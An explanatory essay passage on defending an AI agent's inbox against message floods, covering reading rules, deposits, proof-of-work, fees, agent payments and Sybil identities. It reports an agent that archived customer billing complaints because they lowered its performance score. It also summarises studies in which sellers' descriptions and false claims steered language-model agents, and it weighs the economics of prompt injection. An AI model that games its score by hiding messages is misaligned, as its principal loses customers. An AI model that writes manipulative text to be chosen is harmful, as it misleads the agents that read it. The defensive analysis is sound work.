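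- The stake *d* is a deposit that the recipient sets. Posting it moves a message ahead in the queue. The sender gets it back if the recipient reads and answers the message, and otherwise loses it.
- The reply vocabulary *V* limits what the agent may disclose, from a bare yes or no up to all its private information.

They compared seven reading rules: arrival order, clearing the queue in batches, sorting into folders, newest first, staked mail first, closest match to the agent's published interests, and letting the model choose from one line per message. For memory, an agent could forget the oldest messages, summarise them, keep whole conversations, let the model choose which conversations to keep, or keep only a list of promises.

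#### What an agent forgets

In the memory experiment, an agent organised up to 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees. After two rounds of replies, it had to propose new times for one of the meetings. With 20 meetings under push and a full memory, 97% of its proposals repeated times that an invitee had already rejected, because the rejections had dropped out of its context. Keeping whole conversations reduced this to 80%, and letting the model choose which conversations to keep reduced it to 58%. An agent that kept every reply repeated rejected times in about 11% of its proposals, but it read 10.5 times as many tokens as one that received exactly the conversation it needed.

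The best memory rule depended on the agent's job. Invitees had to avoid promising the same hour twice. Keeping whole conversations did not help them because their promises were spread across many conversations. A short list of promised hours worked best, though 28% of replies still conflicted with an earlier promise at 20 invitations. Even with every earlier reply available, the model offered an hour it had already promised in 60–69% of cases, so a larger context would not have fixed the problem.

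These agents were overloaded with wanted mail and not with junk, but either would displace old replies.

#### Finding the right agents in heavy traffic

Another experiment placed 24 agents with a shared private interest in societies of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 agents. One agent had to find ten of them before its request expired, while every inbox received large amounts of junk. Under push, it found none. When recipients read staked mail first and the requester had a directory of topics or a perfect matching service, it found about 60% of the relevant agents at every size and formed a group in roughly half the societies.

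Requests forwarded through intermediaries depend more than direct requests on how many agents read staked mail first. On a contact network of 1,005 people built from real email records, half the agents read staked mail first and the rest read in arrival order. Direct requests achieved 42% of what they achieved when every agent used the staked rule, and forwarded requests achieved 5%. This is mostly because every inbox along the path has to read a forwarded request. If a fraction *f* of inboxes will read it and it has to pass through *h* of them, its chance of getting through is about *f*^*h*. The average path was 3.7 steps long, and 0.5^3.7 is about 8%.

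Sorting into folders also lost many forwarded requests, even without junk traffic, because the model kept classifying genuine requests as junk. With folders, direct search found 21–26% of what agents with unlimited attention would have found, and forwarded search found 4–10%.

#### Choosing a few messages from 32

In the test closest to ordinary triage, an agent received 32 messages, needed one of them, and could read only four, eight or 16. The message it needed and eight of the others carried stakes.

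| Reading rule | Target read, 4 reads | Target read, 16 reads | Tokens, 4 reads | Tokens, 16 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% | 53% | 500 | 753 |
| Staked mail first | 39% | 100% | 434 | 371 |
| Closest match | 49% | 81% | 410 | 598 |
| Model chooses from previews | 77% | 96% | 1,177 | 1,341 |

When only four messages could be read, letting the model choose them was the only method that found the target most of the time. But reading all 32 messages took 740 tokens, fewer than the model used to choose. The simulated messages were under 25 tokens each, so one-line previews saved nothing. For real emails of 500 tokens, 32 previews as long as the simulated ones would take about 800 tokens and the full messages 16,000, so previewing would easily save tokens overall.

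The stakes helped the agent only by narrowing the set of messages to choose from. Nine messages had stakes, so an agent that picked four of them at random would find the target 44% of the time, and the measured rate was 39%. When the agent could read all nine, it never missed the target. In a variant where messages offered something at a price, the agent opened offers its principal could not afford as often as affordable ones, and considered the budget only when it replied.

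Skipping messages can also improve an agent's judgement. Adding 32 messages to the context of gpt-5.4-mini, a small model, lowered the accuracy of its replies from 93% to 77%. Larger models showed no comparable loss. Letting the small model select eight messages recovered much of the lost accuracy and used less than half as many tokens.

#### How far the results go

Sreedhar and colleagues say they set the heavy traffic high enough to make push fail, so its complete failure shows only that reading in arrival order fails when traffic is heavy enough. The 60% result is more informative because it held steady as the society grew sixteenfold. But only genuine senders posted stakes in those runs, so the stakes perfectly distinguished them from adversarial senders.

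A separate test let attackers post stakes too. Attackers who posted half the required amount gained no priority. When they matched it, the rule amounted to reading messages in order of arrival, which fails in heavy traffic. When they doubled it, the recipient read no genuine requests. A fixed stake therefore protects an inbox only while attackers can't or won't post it. How to set the stake is a question for the theory of deposits.

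Another limitation is that agents that see the same information share one model answer, so a run with 16,000 agents makes only six to 23 model calls. This is a reasonable way to study queues, but it provides little evidence about how 16,000 separate models would behave. One wrong answer also affects every agent in its group. All the models in the main experiments came from one provider.

For an agent under attack, the biggest omission in these simulations is messages written to fool the model that selects which ones to read. The model found the target 77% of the time among honest previews, but an attacker would write previews to get picked.

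### Text written to be chosen

Language models now rank products and choose software tools from descriptions that sellers write, and rewriting a description so that a model will favour the product or tool has become a business called generative engine optimisation. Most experiments on it use product or tool listings instead of inboxes, but a model choosing which messages to read from one-line previews has much the same task.

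Small changes in how a tool is described can greatly affect how often agents choose it. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) added one sentence of self-promotion to a tool's description, and two models then used it more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool. *ToolTweak* (2025) repeatedly revised tool names and descriptions, which raised the selection rate from about 20% to as much as 81%. Paraphrasing descriptions before the agent saw them and filtering out unnatural text both reduced the bias toward the manipulated tools.

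*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested the effects of empty praise and useful information separately in a preregistered experiment. Praise with no checkable content raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models, at least as much as a real specification did. It also raised how often the smaller model picked tools with too little capacity for the job, from 16% to 51%. Position mattered more than praise, since the first of two identical listings had a share of picks about 72 points higher than the second. A sender that can time its arrival in a queue would therefore have an advantage. In a looser earlier study, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second listing.

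*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods of manipulation using the same test on 729 listings. In the strongest method, a model repeatedly queried the ranking system and kept whatever improved a listing's position. This moved 24% of listings into first place. When the same model wrote persuasive text without feedback, it moved 7% into first place. The rankers were small or older models, and even the most resistant one, GPT-4o-mini, was vulnerable.

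They also tested a language model as a filter. When set to flag 6% of untouched descriptions, it caught 60% of the strongest method's texts when one model wrote them, but only 22% when another did. Flagging anything caught by either this filter or a list of promotional words raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, and the second writer still kept almost half its advantage. At that rate, an inbox that receives 50 genuine messages a day would lose five of them.

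A message can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested 13 agents with a software publisher's false statement that a competitor's product was no longer under active development. The statement fooled the agents in 50.7% of decisions, with individual models ranging from almost never fooled to almost always. In a separate test that required the agent to call an installation tool, gpt-5.5 chose the attacker's package in none of 72 cases and claude-opus-5 chose it in 43. A principal therefore can't assume that a newer or larger model will resist false claims. Labelling the statement as the publisher's own opinion did not help, because the agents repeated the label but relied on the claim anyway.

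Their defence checks whether a writer has the authority to make a claim, so it doesn't have to decide whether the claim is true. Software tracks who wrote each description, and a separate model picks out claims about anyone else's product. If the writer has no authority to make such a claim, the software deletes the sentence and the agent decides again. This cut the attack success rate across the 13 agents to 10.3%. The check flagged 0.9% of honest pairs of listings, and applying it to all traffic changed at most 2.6% of honest choices. An inbox could apply the same test to a stranger who writes that the principal's usual supplier is closing down. The check doesn't catch lies that senders tell about themselves.

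*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. Bagga and colleagues added a clause to the ranking prompt asking the model to mark down descriptions that looked misleading or manipulative. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of 14 kinds of overt manipulation, and the listings that used them lost rank. With GPT-5, listings with extreme superlatives fell more than four places out of ten. Bagga and colleagues also had a program search for stealthier prompts. Three of its four starting points were manipulative, and all three drifted towards sober, factual prose that gained only modestly. They conclude that, with the clause in place, the gains come from better content.

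Capable models can evidently recognise a hard sell when asked to look for one. Wang's warning to the agent changed the behaviour of only one model out of five, but it mentioned only that some of the tools came from commercial partners, which is a weaker hint than an order to penalise manipulation. Sober prose can also be false, and the statement about the rival software product was calm and factual in tone. Senders facing a clause that penalises salesmanship will learn to write plainly, and the agent will then have the harder job of checking what they say.

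Competition can also worsen an agent's choices over time, even when no single act is dishonest. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 websites competing for an agent's requests, a tenth of which kept revising their profiles. After 60 days, those sites had 48.6% more exposure, and the quality of the agent's choices had fallen by 1.25 points. Giving weight to what each site had delivered more than reversed the loss in quality, which supports using sender reputation.

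The most practical way to protect an inbox is probably to show the selecting model less of the sender's prose. Wang found that listing capabilities in separate fields, without sales text, raised the smaller model's correct picks from 49% to 88% when a numeric limit determined the right choice. A recipient could ask strangers to fill in a short form with the type of request, the price and the deadline, then shuffle the entries before the model sees them. Senders can still lie in the form, but the recipient can check a stated price more easily than a paragraph of praise.

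### Who gets lost

In the example with 50 genuine messages a day, a filter that loses 2% of genuine mail loses one message a day, or 365 a year. Almost all of the lost messages come from strangers, because the filter lets known correspondents through based on their address. If ten of the 50 messages come from people writing for the first time, and the lost message is always one of theirs, the filter loses 10% of genuine messages from strangers.

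Strangers are also harder to judge. In Lucca's inbox, 63% of emails came from an address that appeared elsewhere in the sample. For those emails, copying the relationship the owner had already given for the sender was right 98.6% of the time. The best language model inferred the relationship correctly from the text alone 60% of the time. The trained classifier never recognised a commercial offer, because it had only five examples to learn from. A business that wants its agent to read emails from new suppliers could easily end up with a filter that hasn't learned to recognise them.

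A principal's own instructions can also cause losses. In one test in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an agent sorted email for a fictional product manager who had asked to see anything from customers. But messages about billing complaints lowered the agent's performance score, and it archived four of them that it should have forwarded or marked as urgent. A principal who rewards an agent for keeping the inbox quiet may lose customers as a result.

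Reading a random sample of rejected mail is a poor way to recover genuine messages, though it is the obvious way to check the filter. The filter in the example rejects about 9,850 junk messages for every genuine one it rejects. Reading 1% of the rejects would cost about 90 cents a day and recover one genuine message every 100 days, or nearly $90 for each one recovered. It would also expose the agent to junk the filter had caught. At 10 cents of expected harm per junk message, that adds almost $1,000 of expected harm for each $5 enquiry recovered, unless the model that reads the sample has no power to act.

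Random sampling doesn't measure the losses well either. After a month, the agent would have read about 2,950 rejected messages. If none were genuine, the principal could be 95% confident only that the filter was losing fewer than ten genuine messages a day, a fifth of the total. A better method is to send the inbox 100 realistic test enquiries from new addresses and count how many arrive. About two would go missing if the filter loses 2% of genuine messages, and about 20 if it loses a fifth.

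To recover wrongly ignored emails, it makes more sense to check those where the filter is uncertain. Lucca tried flagging emails to the owner when the classifier labeled them noise but also marked them as needing a reply or a task. This flagged five of the 231 emails and recovered three of the 12 that the classifier had wrongly ignored. If each flag takes a minute of the owner's time, valued at 50 cents, each recovered email cost about 83 cents. In a flood, though, an attacker could deliberately write messages that trigger flags, so the number of flags per day needs a cap.

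An appeal route puts the work on the sender instead. A rejected stranger gets a notice saying that nobody has read the message and offering another way in, such as a phone number or a form. Honest people will sometimes use it, but agents will too. The iLands agents that Mastodon administrators blocked wrote personal appeals to be let in. If 5% of the rejected senders in the example appealed, the recipient would get nearly 500 appeals a day for the sake of one genuine message, and those appeals would need triage too. An appeal therefore has to require enough of the sender to deter someone sending thousands of messages without deterring an honest stranger sending one.

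Rejection notices also give an attacker feedback. In the GEO-Bench tests, feedback from the ranking system raised the same model's success from 7% to 24%. If every rejection brought an immediate notice, a sender could try different wordings until one passed. The recipient can limit this by waiting a day, then sending the same notice, with no reason or score, to every stranger whose message it has not opened. An honest stranger with an urgent question would then wait a day to learn that the message had not been opened.

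## Making senders pay or post a deposit

An appeal requires a little work from a stranger whose message was rejected. A charge requires computation, money, or a refundable deposit for every first message. Someone with a single question meets this requirement once, while a sender who needs millions of attempts to find one buyer has to meet it millions of times.

### Paying with computation

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested in 1992 that anyone sending an email should first solve a moderately hard problem tied to that email. Their scheme relied on a central authority with a secret key. Adam Back independently invented Hashcash, which needs no authority and became the best-known version. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random. It works like this:

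1. The sender's software writes a line containing the recipient's address, the time and a counter.
2. It computes the hash of that line. If the result doesn't start with the required number of zeros, the software changes the counter and tries again.
3. When a line works, the software attaches it to the message.
4. The recipient's software computes the hash once, then checks that the address is right, the time is recent and the line is new.

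The fastest known way to find a good line is to try one after another. If the hash must start with *k* binary zeros, the sender needs about 2^*k* attempts. For 20 zeros, that is about a million attempts, while checking the result takes one hash. Because the line includes the recipient's address, the sender has to solve a separate puzzle for each recipient.

### How hard the puzzle has to be

Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how long a puzzle would have to take if every email carried one. They assumed a spammer who buys computers that each cost about $1 a day to run, and who wants to make $1 a day in profit from each. Spammers had at times charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, and at that price a computer has to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. To limit each computer to 2,000 emails in the 86,400 seconds of a day, the puzzle has to take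 at least 43 seconds.

But spammers can also hijack other people's computers. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day in 2004, so keeping spam to 1% of that would allow 250 million spam emails a day. If spammers controlled a million machines, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to limit each machine to 250 emails a day. The owners might never notice, because a hijacked machine can solve puzzles while idle.

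The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, so either puzzle might seem bearable. Laurie and Clayton then examined the sending records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Spam per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
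| Legitimate customers over the limit, by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate customers over the limit, by hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because many people turned on their computers just before sending mail, so they couldn't spread the work over the day. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the scheme was infeasible. According to CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable.

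### Charging some senders less

L. Jean Camp and Debin Liu replied that senders need not all do the same amount of work. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu requires more work per email from newcomers and anyone a filter has recently caught sending spam, and less from senders with a clean record. In a simulation where the filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate mail, sending a spam email took about 349 seconds of work on average, and sending a legitimate one took about 52.

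This result depends heavily on the filter, and a recipient with a filter as good as Liu's has already solved most of the problem. Suppose one flag raises the price of a sender's next 15 messages. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of honest mail, honest senders pay the high price on about 14% of their messages. At 5%, they pay it on about 54%. The inexpensive models that sorted phishing emails in the last section misclassified at least a fifth of them.

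Gardner-Stephen's scheme in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* also depends on a spam filter, since it requires a puzzle only for messages the filter finds suspicious. Adam Back used Hashcash more cautiously. A solved puzzle helped a message get past his filter, which reduced false positives, but he didn't require senders to solve one.

Back also objected that Laurie and Clayton had ignored a scheme that requires proof of work only for introductions. In *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), Laurie conceded that this might change the calculations, but said it would bring "lots of complications". The complications look manageable for an agent's inbox, because the agent already keeps a list of known correspondents. Few people write to 60 strangers a day, and someone who writes to one can wait six minutes. The burden would fall on honest businesses that contact many strangers,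 and Liu's discount would not help them until they had built up a record.

### When the sender is an AI agent

In 2004, legitimate senders had to solve puzzles on the computers they owned. An agent's operator can rent more computers, so sending is limited by the rental price rather than by computing time. If a processor core rents for 4 cents an hour, a 346-second puzzle costs about 0.38 cents. The next table adds that to the sending costs calculated earlier and shows how many recipients must accept a $20 job for the campaign to break even.

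| Message | Cost before | Cost with puzzle | Break-even before | Break-even with puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.008 cents | 0.39 cents | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Personal, cheap model | 0.38 cents | 0.77 cents | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Personal, capable model | 3.8 cents | 4.1 cents | 1 in 530 | 1 in 480 |

The puzzle makes template spam about 49 times as expensive to send, but filters already catch most of that spam. It adds only a tenth to the cost of a carefully researched message, which takes the longest to judge. The puzzle would still matter to senders with budgets as small as those of the iLands agents, who spend an average of 23 cents a day. Ten puzzles a day would use a sixth of that.

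Criminals who run agents on stolen cloud accounts pay nothing to write messages or solve the puzzles. Hijacked home computers pose the same problem, but their owners may never notice the extra work, while the owner of a stolen cloud account is more likely to notice because they get a bill. Until the bill arrives, the attacker can send as much as the account's spending limit allows.

A sender who rents computing power pays a cloud company for the computation needed to solve a puzzle. The recipient gets none of that money, and the computation has no other use. Paying the recipient the same amount would deter the sender just as much and would also cover the cost of reading the message.

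### Fees

The effect of charging senders depends partly on who keeps the money. In 2006, AOL and Yahoo planned to charge bulk senders for direct delivery to inboxes. Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist with a rival proposal, told BU Today that he expected the plan to reduce fraudulent email but increase unsolicited commercial email (*how to kill spam dead in its tracks*, 2006). That seems plausible, since an email provider paid for each delivered advertisement has little reason to want fewer of them.

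There is little evidence on how people respond to email postage. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, summarise a 2003 experiment in which Robert Kraut and colleagues charged people for sending email. The senders wrote fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully, and a charge per message reduced their mail more than a flat charge for access. But recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was worth reading. An agent could follow a rule to read paid mail first, but this would help only if paid mail were better.

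A uniform fee drives out the senders who earn the least per message, and their messages may not be the least welcome. A scammer who expects to earn 50 cents per message will pay a 10-cent fee that stops a charity expecting 5 cents. Loder and colleagues found that in their simplest model, with two groups of senders, a fee only transfers money from one party to another unless it is high enough to drive one group out entirely.

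Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008), in *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, object that postage ignores the recipient's ability to respond, which is an advantage of email. A deposit system uses that response to decide who pays.

### Refundable deposits

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash call their version the attention bond. The recipient chooses an amount, φ, and publishes it. A stranger has to post at least that much to write, and the recipient's system destroys any first message that arrives without it. After reading the message, the recipient alone decides whether to keep the money or return it. The recipient can also add senders they like to a list of known correspondents, who can then write without a deposit.

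If the recipient keeps a deposit of φ with probability *p*, the sender's expected cost is *p*·φ. Senders usually know far better than the recipient whether they are writing to one person for a good reason or to a million people at random. The recipient doesn't have to find this out beforehand, because a sender who expects to annoy people faces a higher expected cost under the same rule and can decide not to write.

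Suppose an honest sender and a spammer each send 1,000 messages, and the recipients charge 10 cents. The recipients welcome 80% of the honest sender's messages and 0.1% of the spammer's.

| | Honest sender | Spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome messages | 800 | 1 |
| Total cost with a fee | $100 | $100 |
| Total cost with a deposit | $20 | $99.90 |
| Deposit cost per welcome message | 2.5 cents | $99.90 |

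A spammer pays practically the same under a deposit as under a fee, but a deposit saves the honest sender 80% of the fee, so recipients can ask for more. If a welcome message earns the honest sender $5 and the spammer $20, the spammer expects 2 cents from each message and gives up once the deposit exceeds that. The honest sender expects $4 per message and loses a fifth of its deposits, so it can keep sending until the deposit reaches $20, whereas it would have to stop at a $4 fee.

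Forfeited deposits can also pay for reading the messages. If the recipient keeps a 10-cent deposit on each of 5,000 junk messages, it collects $500. Reading all of them costs about $45, so the agent can buy enough computing to reach the genuine messages too.

An attacker who wants to hijack the agent is harder to deter. If one prompt injection in 1,000 works and brings in $1,000, each message is worth $1 to the attacker on average, so a 10-cent deposit won't deter them. A deposit somewhat above $1 would, but it would cost an honest sender about 20 cents on average. The agent that reads the message may also decide what happens to the deposit, and persuading an agent that a message was useful is probably much easier than persuading it to hand over money. A separate program should make that decision, preferably after the principal has seen whether the message led to anything.

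### When a deposit beats a perfect filter

Loder and colleagues compared the bond with an imaginary free filter that blocks exactly the messages the recipient would rather not read. The bond can do better because some of these messages are worth more to the sender than they cost the recipient. A market researcher might gain 50 cents from an answer that takes 10 cents' worth of the recipient's attention. The filter would block the request, but a payment of 20 cents would leave both better off.

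The comparison needs four quantities. *S* is the most that any sender can gain from a message. *R* is the recipient's average gain after the cost of reading, which is negative if most messages are junk. *G* is the recipient's gain from the best possible message, and η is the share of messages worth reading. The model assumes that gains are evenly spread, that the sender's gain tells nothing about the recipient's, and that the recipient keeps every bond. If sending is free, the best bond for the recipient is (*S* − *R*)/2, and it beats the perfect filter when

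((*S* + *R*)/2)² ≥ ½·η·*S*·*G*.

(The proposition as printed squares the bond itself on the left, but its proof leads to this expression.)

Suppose senders gain between nothing and $1 from a message, and the recipient gains between −90 cents and +10 cents. The recipient's average gain is −40 cents, so the best bond is 70 cents. Senders post it for 30% of their possible messages, and the recipient gains an average of 30 cents on each, or 9 cents per possible message. The perfect filter passes 10% of messages, and the recipient gains an average of 5 cents on each, or half a cent per possible message.

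The filter does better than a deposit when good messages are valuable to the recipient and senders have little to spend. If senders gain at most 20 cents and the recipient's gain ranges from −$5 to +$5, the deposit yields the recipient 5 cents per possible message and the filter yields $1.25. A shop's agent looking for enquiries worth $5 is closer to this case. Real filters make mistakes, and a recipient can use one alongside a deposit.

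The bond outperforms the filter here because it works as a price that the recipient sets and keeps. The result doesn't depend on refunds, so the theorem supports charging senders for attention more than it supports refunding them.

### Recipients who keep every deposit

The basic scheme lets a recipient keep the deposit even when the message was welcome. If all recipients did this, the honest sender in the example would pay $100 instead of $20.

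Loder and colleagues give four reasons why a recipient might return the deposit. A refund shows the sender that the recipient wants to continue. A public record of refunds attracts senders who couldn't otherwise afford the risk. Recipients who compete for the same senders may have to offer better terms. Two parties who expect to write to each other again can save trouble by dropping deposits. These reasons are fairly convincing for a shop that wants suppliers to keep writing, but less so for someone who expects no further business from the sender.

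Even an honest recipient has a reason to set the price too high. In the 70-cent example, a bond of 40 cents, the average harm a message does, would maximise the combined gain. It would let through twice as many messages and raise the combined gain from 13.5 to 18 cents per possible message. Loder and colleagues mention giving forfeited bonds to a charity or a government, which removes the temptation to set the price too high but also the recipient's compensation for reading.

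Some recipients will be frauds. John Levine's *Attention Bonds* (2008) warns that criminals would induce people to write to them and then collect the payments. Agents make this easy, since a fake shop could publish a request for quotes, receive 500 from suppliers' agents and keep every deposit. A sending agent could check how often a recipient returns deposits, but the fake shop can build a good record by sending itself messages and refunding its own deposits.

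### Payment systems for agents

Levine also thought the payments would be impractical. PayPal was handling about 500,000 payments a day in 2008, and he estimated that bonds on even one email in a hundred would require something like a thousand times as many. Someone would also have to check the bonds and reject the fake ones.

Agents now have payment systems made for small automated transactions. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists several, including ones from Google, Visa and Stripe, and finds that x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, carries by far the most traffic. The name comes from 402, "Payment Required", a long-standing but rarely used web status code. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server returns this code with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. *Can Trustless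 Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that a third party called a facilitator then verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. An inbox could charge strangers in the same way.

Usage figures for x402 overstate how much real trade it carries. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days on a blockchain called Base. About 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of each other in November 2025. Another 64% of payments stayed inside groups of linked wallets, which could be fake trade or a company's internal bookkeeping.

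The remaining 15% went to recipients outside any identified group. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 of this money to services in x402's main catalogue. Independent trade may be much larger, up to about $20 million, because many recipients are unidentified. But few listed sellers have much business. Payments for the catalogue's 25,163 offers on Base go to just 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

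The same data do show that the payment system can handle a large volume. Base processed about 488,000 of these payments a day, close to PayPal's total in 2008, and network fees were about a quarter of a cent per payment. Levine's cost objection is therefore much weaker for an agent that reads 200 messages a day, though not for the world's email.

x402 as it stands makes payments and doesn't hold deposits. The facilitator passes money to the seller and never sends any back, so a refund needs a second payment or a neutral account that holds the money in the meantime. Two transfers would cost about half a cent, compared with 0.9 cents for reading a message. Extra safeguards can cost more than the reading itself. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, propose checking each payment against a network of trust before it goes through, at a cost of 4 to 21 cents.

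Payment systems also have security flaws. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) demonstrated cheap attacks that let a buyer receive a service without paying, or made a buyer pay and get nothing. If an inbox charged senders through a system with these flaws, the first kind of attack would let spammers send messages for free, and the second would take an honest sender's money without delivering the message.

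### Auctions for a place in the queue

An auction adjusts the charge to demand, whereas a fixed charge is too low on busy days and needlessly high on quiet ones. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction for companies that run language models, in which users bid to have their requests processed sooner.

Each user bids what it would be worth to them to move from the back of the queue to the front. Suppose three users bid 10, 6 and 2 cents, and the middle place is worth half as much as the front. The auction serves them in that order and charges each user for the loss they cause the others. With the first user in front, the second gets 3 cents of value and the third gets none. If the first user went last, the other two would get 6 cents and 1 cent, so the first user pays the difference of 4 cents. Likewise, the second user pays 1 cent and the third pays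 nothing. Users do best by bidding their true value, because a user's bid affects their place in the queue, while the price of that place depends on the losses to others.

In the real system, the auction groups requests that begin with the same text, because processing them together takes less computation, and puts the group with the highest average bid first. In tests this raised the total value to users by 12–18.6% over an order that ignored bids, and by up to 100% when the values of requests were not independent. Sorting only by bid would have produced even more value, but it made the average wait up to 12 times as long. Harris and colleagues also built a bidding agent that scales its bids up or down to stay within a budget.

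A recipient could auction places in its reading queue in much the same way. But a model provider doesn't much mind whose request it processes first, whereas an agent can lose money by reading the wrong message. The auction maximises value to the bidders without counting the recipient's gains or losses. An attacker who expects $1 from a prompt injection would truthfully bid $1 and be read before a customer who bid 50 cents. The recipient would do better to rank each message by its bid plus its estimated value to the recipient, minus the expected harm, but making those estimates still requires good triage.

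### Rich attackers and poor strangers

Attackers outbid genuine senders in a test by Sreedhar and colleagues, but doing so could be expensive. Suppose an agent reads 200 messages a day, highest deposit first, and its 50 genuine correspondents post $1 each. A rival who posts $1.01 on each of 200 messages takes up all the agent's reading for the day. If the agent keeps the deposits, the rival loses $202 a day, whereas sending 5,000 template messages to an inbox without deposits would cost 40 cents. The agent loses 50 enquiries worth $5 each, or $250, but collects $202.

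That $202 would pay for reading more than 22,000 further messages, so an agent that can buy more computing could read the genuine mail too. Outbidding is a more serious threat when the scarce resource is the principal's own time, because money can't quickly buy more of it. In that case, the recipient could set a minimum deposit and choose at random among everyone who posted it, so that a higher bid gives no advantage. The rival would then have to send many more messages, each with its own deposit, to crowd out the rest.

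Poor honest senders have no such remedy. Levine gave the examples of a student in Iraq and someone writing from a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal. A $2 deposit would take a large part of their weekly spending money, and they probably had no bank account to pay it from. A refund helps only those who can find the money first, and Tenner couldn't raise the stake for its one promising job.

Deposits are also a greater burden on senders who need to approach many strangers. A new supplier that writes to 500 shops with a $1 deposit ties up $500 and, if 20% of its messages are unwelcome, loses $100. An established competitor is already on the shops' lists and pays nothing. Deposits therefore favour existing suppliers, even when a new one has a better offer, and the shop's principal may never learn about the offer it missed.

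A recipient can make payment less of a barrier for poor senders by accepting an introduction from a known correspondent instead, or by reserving part of its reading budget for people who pay nothing. A discount for anyone who claims to be poor would be easy to abuse. Giving each stranger one free message would be fairer, as long as an attacker can't pose as many strangers.

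## Limiting how many identities one attacker can hold

An agent that gives every stranger one free message has to decide what counts as a stranger. If it counts email addresses, an attacker who was sending 5,000 messages a day from one address can instead send one message from each of 5,000 addresses, and all of them will get through. Blocking an address after a complaint also fails, because the attacker still has 4,999 others.

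Tenner found that addresses and cryptographic keys are nearly free. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) points out that an attacker in an open system can create any number of identities but usually has limited resources, such as the machines it controls. Most defences against Sybil attacks therefore try to tie each identity to something scarce.

### Douceur's result

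Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a computer can tell from messages alone that two identities belong to different parties. In the paper's model, every message reaches everyone within a fixed time and nobody can break the cryptography. A party can therefore prove that two messages came from the same identity, but can't prove that it holds no other identities. Defenders have a harder job on the real internet than in this model, which makes a negative result in the model more convincing.

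If no trusted authority says who is who, the computer can test newcomers itself or accept those that existing members vouch for. The only direct test is a task that one party couldn't do for two identities at once, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. If a puzzle is easy enough for an old laptop, an attacker with 100 times as much computing power can pass as 100 people.
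- If the tests happen at different times, an attacker can reuse the same machine for each one and present any number of identities. A computer that takes 346 seconds per puzzle can introduce about 250 a day.
- If *q* vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, *q* attackers working together can vouch for as many false identities as they like.
- If members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can gain extra identities through vouching. With 90 honest members and three vouchers per newcomer, it can approach 30 separate groups of three, one after another, and end up with 30 identities.

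Douceur concluded that testing works only if everyone has nearly equal resources and all tests across the system happen at the same moment. Vouching works only if a newcomer needs more vouchers than there are attackers. An agent's inbox can hardly meet these conditions, because strangers write on different days, some from phones and others from data centres.

Some systems that appear to have no authority rely on a hidden one. A service that allows one account per internet address, for example, depends on the organisations that hand out addresses. Douceur warned that people who change how such an authority works can undermine the security of systems that rely on it, even systems they have never heard of.

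*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. But Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. According to the survey, in practice someone has to check by hand or in person, and the authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Several identities for the price of one

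Many services make identities cost money, for example by requiring a phone number to open an account. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can pay much less per identity than the designer intended, because one phone number can often verify several accounts.

Suppose a resource costs *K* and can support *m* identities, and each identity costs a further *c*. Someone who needs one identity pays *K* + *c*, and the designer expects an attacker to pay that much for each. But an attacker who puts *m* identities on every resource pays only *K*/*m* + *c* per identity. For example, if a phone number costs 50 cents and verifies five accounts, and each account costs another 5 cents, the designer expects the attacker to pay 55 cents per account, but the attacker pays 15. The designer's estimate is too high by a factor of (*K* + *c*)/(*K*/*m* + *c*), which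 is about 3.7 here and never more than *m*.

Making phone numbers more expensive widens the gap between what an honest newcomer and an attacker pay per identity. If the price of a number rises from 50 cents to $1, the newcomer pays $1.05 and the attacker pays 25 cents. If the service instead adds the extra 50 cents to the separate cost of each account, the newcomer still pays $1.05, but the attacker pays 65 cents.

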